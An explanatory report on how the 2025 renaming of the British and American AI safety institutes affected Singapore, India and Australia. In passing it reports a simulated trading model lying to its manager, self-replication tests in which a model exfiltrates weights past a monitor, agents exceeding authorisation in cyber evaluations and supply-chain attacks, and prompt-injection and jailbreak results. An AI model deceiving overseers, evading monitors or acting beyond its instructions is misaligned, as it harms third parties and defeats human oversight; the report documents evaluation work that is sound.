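# How the 2025 changes to the UK and US AI safety institutes affected the institutes of Singapore, India and Australia

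## What were the smaller institutes meant to do, and what did they need from Britain and the United States?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, usually without any power to compel the companies that develop them. Britain created the first one in November 2023. The United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada followed within months, and in November 2024 nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to coordinate the work. The other governments relied most on Britain and the United States, which both changed their institutes in 2025. In February, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI, under either name). In June, the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

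These two decisions, referred to here as the 2025 shift, mattered to countries that had no part in them. At the time, Singapore had a young institute, India had only just announced one, and Australia had none. No developer of the most capable models was based in any of the three countries. How much the shift could affect them depends on what their institutes were meant to do and how much of that work they could do alone.

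### From Bletchley to Seoul

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. Ministers made the taskforce permanent that November, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new body the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It would test advanced systems, do basic research on safety, and pass information between governments, companies and researchers. According to the same paper, the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and would not be responsible for a company's decision to release a model.

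The United States announced its own institute the same month and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Japan followed in February 2024. By June, *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) reported that the spread of these institutes was known as the "Bletchley effect". *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese bodies and found that each was a technical organisation inside government, with a mandate confined to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The European Union's AI Office does similar testing but, unlike these three, can also enforce the EU's AI Act.

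The second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, produced a plan to link a handful of national bodies in a network. Ten countries, including Australia and Singapore, and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). India did not sign it, although it had signed the declaration at Bletchley and joined a separate ministerial statement at Seoul. The signatories said they might share information about models, exchange or jointly create tests, and set up common technical resources. The statement is loosely worded ("may include", "where appropriate") and contains no promise of access to the models themselves.

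The signatories could not easily have promised access either, because most of them had none to give. An institute without legal powers sees only what developers choose to show it. Even the British founding paper says only that companies had pledged priority access to the taskforce and that the government would "seek" the same for the institute. According to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, 16 companies at Seoul undertook to take input from governments and safety institutes when deciding which risks would be unmanageable, but this commitment was also voluntary. Araujo and colleagues mention press reports from April 2024 that some developers had failed to give the British institute the access it wanted, though the institute denied this.

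Araujo and colleagues suggest that companies cooperated partly because of the threat of tougher rules: a developer that refuses a government's request may later face a law. British officials, as Hersey (2024) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, credited the quality of their team, but expected promised legislation to make it easier to bring in more companies. Both inducements are weaker in a small country. Singapore's minister for communications and information, Josephine Teo, told a conference in May 2024 that she had no immediate plans for a general AI law. A Californian company would lose little by putting off a request from a new, untested team in Singapore or Canberra. India has more bargaining power because of its enormous number of users, but at the end of 2024 it had no institute to use it. All three countries could realistically get access to the newest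 models only through a larger partner.

### Two kinds of testing

How much an institute needs such a partner depends on what it wants to test. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, as OpenAI's o1 was when it came out in December 2024. Frontier risk is the severe harm that such models could cause or enable, for instance through cyber-attacks or weapons of mass destruction. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) reports that language models' accuracy on a set of 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. This rise shows why governments worried, since microbiology knowledge that is useful in medicine could also help someone trying to make a biological weapon.

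Frontier risk also includes loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. The British paper describes a demonstration by Apollo Research, a British testing organisation, which set up an AI model as a share trader for an invented company. The researchers told the model that insider trading was illegal, pressured it with messages about looming bankruptcy, and then had a "colleague" pass it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and frequently lied when its manager asked about the trade. UK AISI noted that this was one simulated example, which does not show how often such behaviour would occur in practice.

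In pre-deployment testing, an outside body tests a model before its release. This is useful because the developer can still strengthen the safeguards or postpone the release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes how the British and American institutes jointly tested that model, which was released on 22 October 2024. They did the same for o1 six weeks later. The British institute's methods included automated question sets, "red-teaming" (in which experts try to break a model's safeguards), and trials that measure whether novices do better at a harmful task with the model than with a search engine.

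Application testing instead examines a product built on a model and how people use it. For example, Singapore's Project Moonshot, a toolkit that The Straits Times described at its launch in May 2024, lets a business check whether its chatbot understands local languages and whether a hostile user can provoke it into producing violent content. One component detects abuse in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. A government can do all this with models already on sale, and the results may be more immediately useful to most of its citizens than a study of bioweapons. But these tests don't show whether the underlying model could help someone plan a cyber-attack.

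### Five kinds of support

Small institutes therefore needed the most help with their work on frontier risk. A large institute could help with model access, provide test methods and software, run joint exercises, share information, and lend political backing.

Early access to models is the hardest kind of help to replace. If a team in Singapore could examine a new model a month before release, it could try to get the model to write malicious code, tell the developer what worked, and warn its own government in advance. Without that access, the team can start only on release day, with the version that every customer receives. A larger institute cannot share its access without the developer's agreement, but it can vouch for a partner or invite it to join a test.

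A larger institute also has reasons to refuse to share information. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorts the information the two institutes hold by whether it contains companies' secrets and whether a leak could speed up rivals or help attackers. She puts access to unreleased models and pre-release test results in the most restricted tier, which she proposes the institutes should not share with the whole network by default, though they might share it with a trusted ally. Her paper is a proposal, not a record of how the institutes behaved. Her reasoning still poses a problem for small institutes, because the access and results they were least able to obtain alone were also what a larger partner, dependent on the same companies' goodwill, had most reason to withhold.

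Test methods and software are easier to share. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung, then the British institute's director and chief technology officer, wrote in *Our First Year* that their tests had taken thousands of hours to build. A team of five or ten people could not repeat that work, but it could download dozens of ready-made tests that the institute released that month. It could also download Inspect, the institute's free platform for running such tests, which other governments were already using. Thurnherr would share this kind of software without hesitation, but she is more cautious about detailed instructions for drawing dangerous abilities out of a model, which criminals could also use. Some tests also require knowledge that few governments have. For example, an institute needs someone who knows the right answers to questions about chemical weapons before it can mark a model's replies.

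In a joint testing exercise, several institutes run the same tests on the same models and compare their methods and results. The network's first exercise, led by American, British and Singaporean experts in late 2024, showed that small differences in method can alter a result. A small institute working alone may never notice that an alarming or reassuring score comes from the way it set up the test. Comparing its work with that of other institutes exposes such errors and trains its staff.

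Shared information lets an institute advise its government about a model it has never tested. This information might include another institute's results, a forecast of what the next generation of models will do, or a warning about an incident. It might also include organisational advice on how to hire researchers or negotiate with a company, which Thurnherr would share freely. For test results, she recommends deciding case by case once the model is public. Ilott and Leung acknowledge that their UK institute could not publish everything it found because the results often contained sensitive material, so a partner on good terms with it could know much more than a reader of its website.

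Thurnherr's scheme covers only information, so it leaves out political backing, which is difficult to measure. But an institute has to win its budget from ministers who may care more about getting businesses to adopt AI. If the British and US governments treat frontier risk as urgent, officials elsewhere can more easily argue for funding research on it. Campaigners did use this argument. When Australia finally announced an institute in November 2025, Australians for AI Safety welcomed the country joining Britain, the United States and others in tackling frontier risk (*AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement*, EIN Presswire, 2025).

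### The five countries at the turn of 2025

Britain had by far the most developed institute. Beyond the initial £100 million, the government had promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, provided that the institute could show a continuing need. In February 2024 UK AISI had 23 technical researchers and aimed for a team of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By November it had evaluated 16 models, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all worked with it on tests of their most advanced systems. (The £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff that the institute now advertises are later figures.)

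The American institute was much smaller than the British one, with $10 million for 2024–25 and around a dozen staff. Its strength was its agreements. In August 2024 it signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. Such memoranda state an intention to cooperate and are normally not legally binding. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says that they set the terms for access to each company's major new models before and after release, and that the American institute would work closely with the British one on feedback to both companies. Britain and the United States had already agreed in April 2024 to make their testing compatible.

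Singapore agreed to work with the British institute on the day that institute launched. In May 2024 it designated the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its own AI safety institute. The centre had received $37 million in set-up funding in 2022, more than three times the American institute's annual budget. That comparison somewhat overstates Singapore's spending on AI safety, because the money was for research on digital trust in general. Araujo and colleagues could not establish how much the centre received afterwards, or tell from public information whether the new title had changed its work. Even so, money does not seem to have been the main difference between the two institutes. The American institute was in the same country as the developers and had agreements with two of them.

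Australia belonged to the network although it had no safety institute. The American organisers had invited each member's safety institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office", and Australia had a national science agency, CSIRO. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, CSIRO was putting A$2.2 million a year into research on the risks of synthetic content, such as faked images and recordings. Australia could contribute this work to the network's research, but it was very different from testing unreleased models for their ability to assist an attack.

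India had no institute and was not among the network's first ten members, though the government's national AI programme included safety. Mohanty and Bharadwaj had argued in June 2024 that an institute would keep India involved in the international discussions that followed Bletchley. They also expected Indian companies to support one, partly because being able to test AI nationally might prevent heavier regulation. The government announced its institute in January 2025, weeks before Britain renamed the first AI safety institute.

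## What did Britain change when it renamed its institute?

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Days earlier, at a summit in Paris, 60 countries, including India, had endorsed a declaration on ethical and inclusive AI that Britain and the United States refused to sign. Thian considered the two events together in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, an article for the Asian news site GovInsider. She wondered what would happen to the institutes' network and to a three-month-old agreement between Britain and Singapore.

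According to the UK government's press release for the announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on AI that helps people develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office. The institute would also assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

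Kyle nevertheless said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the House of Commons committee that oversees his department. He explained that other departmental programmes already dealt with bias, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed". (Anyone can download and modify an open model, whereas the developer of a closed one keeps control of it.)

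In the same letter, Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He repeated the warning that day in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025). The institute's remit therefore still included loss of control, although "security" might suggest only human attackers. Kyle also promised in the statement to share the institute's research with "our allies".

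### Did the work stay the same?

The AI Security Institute has published enough to check Kyle's assurance. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists 25 posts from February 2024 until the renaming and about 70 from then until late October 2026. The list is an imperfect guide to how staff spent their time, especially because the institute withholds its most sensitive findings, but it shows which subjects the institute started and stopped publishing on.

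In May 2024 the institute reported testing models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities, their ability to act as agents (carrying out a series of steps on their own), and their safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published a year later, covers all of these and adds criminal misuse and "societal resilience", the study of what happens as AI spreads through the economy and public life.

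Cyber research grew the most visibly. The institute mentions more than 80 automated cyber tests in its agenda, along with plans for "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. In early 2026, it published results for seven models on two such ranges. It then tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish.

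The new name probably doesn't explain most of this growth. The institute's blog had no post in 2025 devoted to measuring how well models can hack, and the run of such posts began about a year after the renaming. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, models began that year to complete cyber tasks that typically require ten years' experience, whereas in 2023 they had managed only apprentice-level tasks. That improvement would have given the institute good reason to study hacking even if it had kept "Safety" in its name.

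Chemical and biological work continued, but outsiders can see little of it, and the agenda deliberately gives no details. Beaumont (2025), then the institute's interim director, reports in *Our 2025 year in review* that its staff tested biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic and found dozens of vulnerabilities. In October 2026 the institute published a study of open models that work with proteins. It found that removing dangerous material from their training data was an effective safeguard, though further training might undo it.

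The announcement created only one new research team, which studies criminal misuse. Its researchers wrote requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from a company without alerting the auditors, and gave many variants of them to a range of models. Another model then graded each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that these early tests used only text and single questions, and measured whether a model would comply. They did not establish whether the model's advice would help a criminal.

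Research on loss of control also expanded, contrary to what the new name might suggest. In August 2024 the institute had announced work on "safety cases" (structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting), with a focus on loss of control. Within about two months of the renaming, it published a paper on supervising AI agents that might work against their users. It then released RepliBench, a set of tests of whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one task, a model must smuggle out another model's weights (the numbers that make it work) while doing a legitimate job, without a monitoring model noticing.

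AI models' success rate on self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's trends report. These figures measure ability under test conditions, and the institute had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. By February 2026, the institute's Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems behave as intended, had raised £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects.

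In 2026 the institute disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A later post examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). By then the institute had tightened the security of its test environment. The episode shows that misuse and loss of control are hard to separate, since a test of hacking ability became a case of agents exceeding their instructions.

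The institute continued its work on safeguards. Ten days before the renaming, it published principles for testing them, and a year later it described an automated attack that could break the best-defended systems.

The institute's research on social effects suggests that it did not drop the subject. Beaumont cites a study of AI persuasion, published in *Science*, with more than 76,000 participants. The institute has also studied whether chatbots misinform voters, whether they flatter their users, and how much they raise productivity at work. Its agenda includes people's overreliance on AI and threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market. Bias and free speech are missing, but none of the 25 posts before the renaming was devoted to them either.

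The British and American institutes stopped publishing joint reports on models they had tested before release. They reported on two such models in late 2024, and the British institute's publication list contains no later report of that kind. The next joint assessment on the list, from July 2026, covers Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Testing before release continued, for example on an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025.

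Kyle's assurance was therefore largely accurate about the research, although the institute did take on new subjects. Beaumont, one of its leaders, wrote in December 2025 that it had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit", which fits poorly with the claim that nothing would change.

### Money, staff and the security services

The institute became much larger after 2025. In May 2024 its technical team had just over 30 researchers. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's *About* listed more than 100 technical staff, funding of £66 million a year and over £15 million for grants. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) reports that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and secured access agreements with the major developers.

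In the Budget of October 2026, the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, nearly twice its annual funding, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Treasury said the money would go towards standards to guard against AI's risks, LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* reported. The promise came after a series of security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and in the same week that governments and companies shut down websites because AI had found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. These events are a more plausible cause of the increase than the change of name 20 months earlier.

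The institute had ties to the security services before it was renamed. Markson (2024), in *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*, lists the AI Safety Institute among the laboratory's partners in November 2024, alongside Dstl, the NCSC and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The ties became closer in September 2025, when Adam Beaumont, until then GCHQ's chief AI officer, became interim director. MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* described the appointment as a step towards defence and away from safety. Under Beaumont, the institute ran exercises with national security officials to prepare for more capable models.

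He returned to GCHQ in August 2026. His successor is Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser who had helped to set up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Nate Burnikell, who became chief strategy officer, had led the institute's research and evaluation teams, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. The new leaders therefore came more from among people who had set up or worked at the institute than from the intelligence agencies. Jade Leung, chief technology officer since 2024, gave up that post at the end of September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

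UKTN also reported that the government had scrapped the institute's parent department. A foreign partner that dealt with the founding director, Oliver Ilott, in the summer of 2025 was dealing with his second successor a year later, while the ministry was changing too. Such turnover can slow cooperation even if neither side wants less of it.

The institute's connection with the NCSC has continued under the new leadership. In October 2026 ministers asked the two bodies to help develop ways to contain incidents caused by AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

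### Two lines of criticism

Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, responded to the renaming by warning about the military use of AI. She argued that frontier models are dangerous in defence systems because attackers can exploit their weaknesses and may be able to extract sensitive training data. She welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate these risks, but feared that it would approve such systems too early after a superficial review. She argued that proper evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships".

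The government gave her some grounds for concern when the press release renaming the institute also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its Claude models in public services. The government therefore wanted both to use a company's products and to judge their dangers. The institute also depends on developers giving it access voluntarily, so a developer that disliked its findings could withdraw that access.

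So far the British institute's published work doesn't look like uncritical approval of companies' models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted in July 2026 that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on their latest models listed several vulnerabilities the institute had found. In September the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. These findings answer part of Khlaaf's criticism, but her main worry was about military systems, and the institute's public list includes no evaluation of one. Any such work would probably be secret, so outsiders can't tell whether she was right.

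Other critics objected to the narrower definition of harm. Thian quoted a sarcastic remark from the technology site The Register, "Enjoy your biased, racist AI", and public comments that AI safety also includes transparency, data security and responsible use. The government replied that it handled bias elsewhere. That is reasonable if the other programmes are adequate, but it means that discrimination is not a priority for Britain's best-equipped team for testing AI.

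The institute's focus on serious crime has also not satisfied everyone. In a Commons exchange in May 2026, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that the institute's pre-release testing had not stopped xAI's chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. A minister had just pointed to rules on how companies use AI and to new powers over illegal content from chatbots. Dodds' example shows the limits of a voluntary system more than an effect of the renaming, because the institute could not have blocked Grok's release under either name.

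### What remained on offer abroad

Foreign institutes could still use Britain's software, especially Inspect, the free testing platform. Since the renaming, the institute has added a toolkit for running AI agents in sealed environments, ControlArena, which is a library for experiments in supervising agents, and programs that help researchers read long records of what an agent did. It has also published a statistical method for judging results from a small number of tests, which is useful to teams that cannot run thousands of them.

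Joint research also remained available, but only on subjects the British government had chosen. A joint exercise in July 2025 tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber risks, and in 2026 Britain announced cooperation with the Australian institute and with Germany. Singapore, India and Australia could all expect the British institute to be interested in proposals on cyber-attacks, agents or the strength of safeguards, but a proposal on discrimination in hiring or welfare systems no longer clearly fit its work.

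Access to unpublished findings was less certain. The AI Security Institute says in its agenda that it concentrates on informing the rest of the British government, the US government and "national security partners", and engages "broadly" with the network and other governments. It doesn't name the security partners. Australia is more likely to be one than Singapore or India because it belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with Britain and the United States, so the emphasis on security may have helped some foreign institutes more than others.

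## What did the United States change when it replaced its AI Safety Institute?

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that he would turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented the change as a break with the past, whereas Peter Kyle had said four months earlier that the British institute's work would not change. Lutnick complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that national security had long served as cover for "censorship and regulations", and promised that these would no longer limit innovators. The center stayed inside NIST and still could not compel developers to do anything.

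### What Lutnick asked for

Some of the tasks in the statement resembled the old institute's work. CAISI would write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, help companies develop voluntary standards, and sign voluntary agreements with developers, as the old institute had done with OpenAI and Anthropic. A team in Canberra can use published guidelines without asking anyone, but the agreements help it less. Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the US government, but he didn't ask it to help allies reach the same companies.

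CAISI was also to lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list omits loss of control. "Such as" leaves room for it, but it fits poorly under "demonstrable" because much of the evidence then came from contrived tests, such as Apollo Research's simulated share trader. A foreign institute could hope to work with CAISI on the listed risks, since a model that can write malicious code in the United States can also do so in Singapore, and unclassified results are easier to share. However, Lutnick told CAISI to develop its tests with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies, which are likely to be more guarded with foreigners than NIST's scientists are.

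Two other tasks concern America's rivals. CAISI would compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, track how widely people were adopting foreign systems, and look for security flaws, backdoors (hidden ways of controlling or entering a system) and foreign influence. Other institutes would mainly read the results of this work. An Indian ministry deciding whether to allow a Chinese model on its computers can read them for free, and would find them expensive to reproduce. It should also remember that the department publishing them wants American companies to win.

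CAISI's last task, the least welcoming to other countries, was to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* identified the first duty as new. The institutes of Singapore, India and Australia advise governments that can regulate companies. If Australian researchers found a dangerous flaw in an American model and recommended a binding rule, CAISI's instructions could require it to argue against the rule. The second duty made CAISI a potential rival to any country that wanted others to adopt its testing methods, as Singapore might with Project Moonshot.

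The statement doesn't mention the network or any allied institute, but CAISI stayed in the network.

### What the center did

Much of CAISI's work had begun before Lutnick took office, and the old institute was already moving towards security work under President Biden. In November 2024 it set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). Its first members, listed in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, were the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to pool their experts and equipment to test models for nuclear, chemical, biological, cyber and conventional military abilities. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. All are American, so a foreign institute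 would learn of the taskforce's findings only if those agencies chose to share them.

The center also continued to do ordinary standards work. NIST lists a guide to the statistics of testing language models and an initiative on standards for AI agents among the center's output. CAISI also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, evaluate AI before agencies use it. Singapore's institute could find this material useful because it is interested in application testing.

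CAISI's best-known publications are its evaluations of Chinese models, which President Trump's AI Action Plan required. The first, in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). On software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

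The differences in security were much larger. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from its user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and handed over passwords. The testers also used a common "jailbreak", a way of wording a request to get round a model's safeguards. The same DeepSeek model then answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

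Lutnick concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". American AI is also foreign to the governments of Singapore and India. The test results are still useful to them, but his conclusion reflects an American interest that they don't share.

In December 2025, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The testers asked it politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured how often its answers matched Chinese Communist Party talking points. They matched about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. Testing in English alone would have missed most of the problem, so an institute in a multilingual country such as Singapore has reason to run this kind of test itself.

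CAISI used a more developed method to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. It combined the results of different benchmarks by adapting item response theory, a technique for analysing examinations (CAISI, 2026). The adapted method treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI reports ability on a scale where every extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so on this scale GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high.

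By this measure the Chinese model was about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied about two. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick only those that favoured American models. Two of the nine were unpublished, so developers were unlikely to have trained on them, but other institutes can't rerun them to check the scores. CAISI also found that V4 Pro cost less to run than the closest American equivalent on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs.

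CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) also reported mixed results. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, came out in June with hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten tests that involved writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), but none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it.

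CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website and ran it on rented servers, which any team with enough computing power could do. But it tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. An institute in India or Australia would need the developers' help to make the same comparison.

Cooperation with Britain also continued. The UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot AI released the model. In the test, Kimi K3 attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no defenders, so the single success shows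 a threat to small, badly protected companies more than to well-guarded ones.

### The troubles of 2026

Transformer described CAISI as "sidelined" in July 2026, citing four developments. Other reports confirm most of this account but differ on some details.

In April, the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that he was four days into the job and attributes his removal to his ties to Anthropic, where he had been a researcher. The Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, also reports that some officials blamed this feud for his removal. The removal is beyond doubt, but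 the evidence for the motive comes largely from anonymous sources.

In May the Commerce Department took down a notice about agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Transformer found no explanation, but the Wall Street Journal's sources said White House officials wanted the notice offline while they finished an executive order on AI. Neither article reports that anyone cancelled the agreements.

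Trump signed that order on 2 June. It invited companies to submit advanced models for government testing before release, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials then told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the order. CAISI kept testing models internally. Some officials suspected that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing, and complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI supported CAISI and called for it to have more resources.

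CAISI still published some reports during the halt. It released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July (CAISI, 2026) and the joint report with Britain six days later. Both concerned Chinese models, and neither included the censorship tests of the 2025 reports. In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department to ask why it had blocked CAISI's reports. He also criticised CAISI for refusing to publish its findings on how Chinese models manipulate content. In November the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

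CAISI was useful to the government as a technical adviser, but it had little say when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to cut off foreign access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. CAISI appears to have tested the models days earlier, and its new director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what they could do, but Transformer concluded that presidential advisers and senior officials made the decision among themselves. Two other reports also suggest that CAISI had limited influence. The Wall Street Journal noted that a White House memo on national security left CAISI out of its section on AI threats, and NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* pointed out that the center had no place in Gold Eagle, a new federal programme for coordinating reports of software flaws. However, Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Politico report that Fall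 held the talks with Anthropic about restoring access.

Fall resigned on 20 July after about three months. The administration gave no reason. Khanna claimed that the White House had ousted Fall too, but the news reports do not go that far. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over temporarily.

### Resources and standing

CAISI receives $10 million a year, the same as its predecessor had for 2024–25. It also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, so Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million. The British institute has almost six times as much funding by Transformer's count, and about eight times as much by the Associated Press's count, which leaves out the loan. It also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

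The OpenAI and Anthropic reports that list the British institute's discoveries list none by CAISI. Transformer ranks CAISI's staff among the best technical experts in Washington, so this may not reflect their quality. They include Paul Christiano, who led work on model alignment at OpenAI. But a small institute looking for a partner to train its researchers or check its results would find more capacity at the British institute.

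One bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give CAISI a basis in law and raise its budget to $20 million. A broader draft bill would authorise $100 million, about as much as Britain spends on its own institute, but its other provisions left it with little chance of passing.

By November 2026 the center had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In September Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The center still had no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politicians would alter or suppress findings to please the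 industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more prominence and money. Foreign partners could not be sure who now decided what the center was allowed to share.

### A new name or a new purpose?

Observers disagreed from the start about how much Lutnick had changed. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the center's main role as "more or less the same", since it would still test models, write guidance and deal with companies. A month later, Carvao (2025) called the new name a sign of "a deeper change in national priorities", away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and competitiveness. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, also considered the renaming more than cosmetic.

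FedScoop's view fits the technical work. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it had kept testing frontier models as it did under Biden. The TRAINS taskforce grew, and CAISI kept its relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. The concern with rivals was not entirely new either, because the Biden administration had set up TRAINS partly to stop adversaries from misusing American technology.

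Carvao's view better fits what the center offers other countries. Under its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute had made international collaboration a priority, and in late 2024 it published what it and the British institute had found in two American models. CAISI's main public assessments since then have each evaluated a Chinese model and compared it with American ones. Foreign institutes have learned a good deal from these assessments about DeepSeek and Kimi, but much less about the American models their citizens and companies rely on. CAISI may well have continued to share its findings on those models with their developers and other federal agencies.

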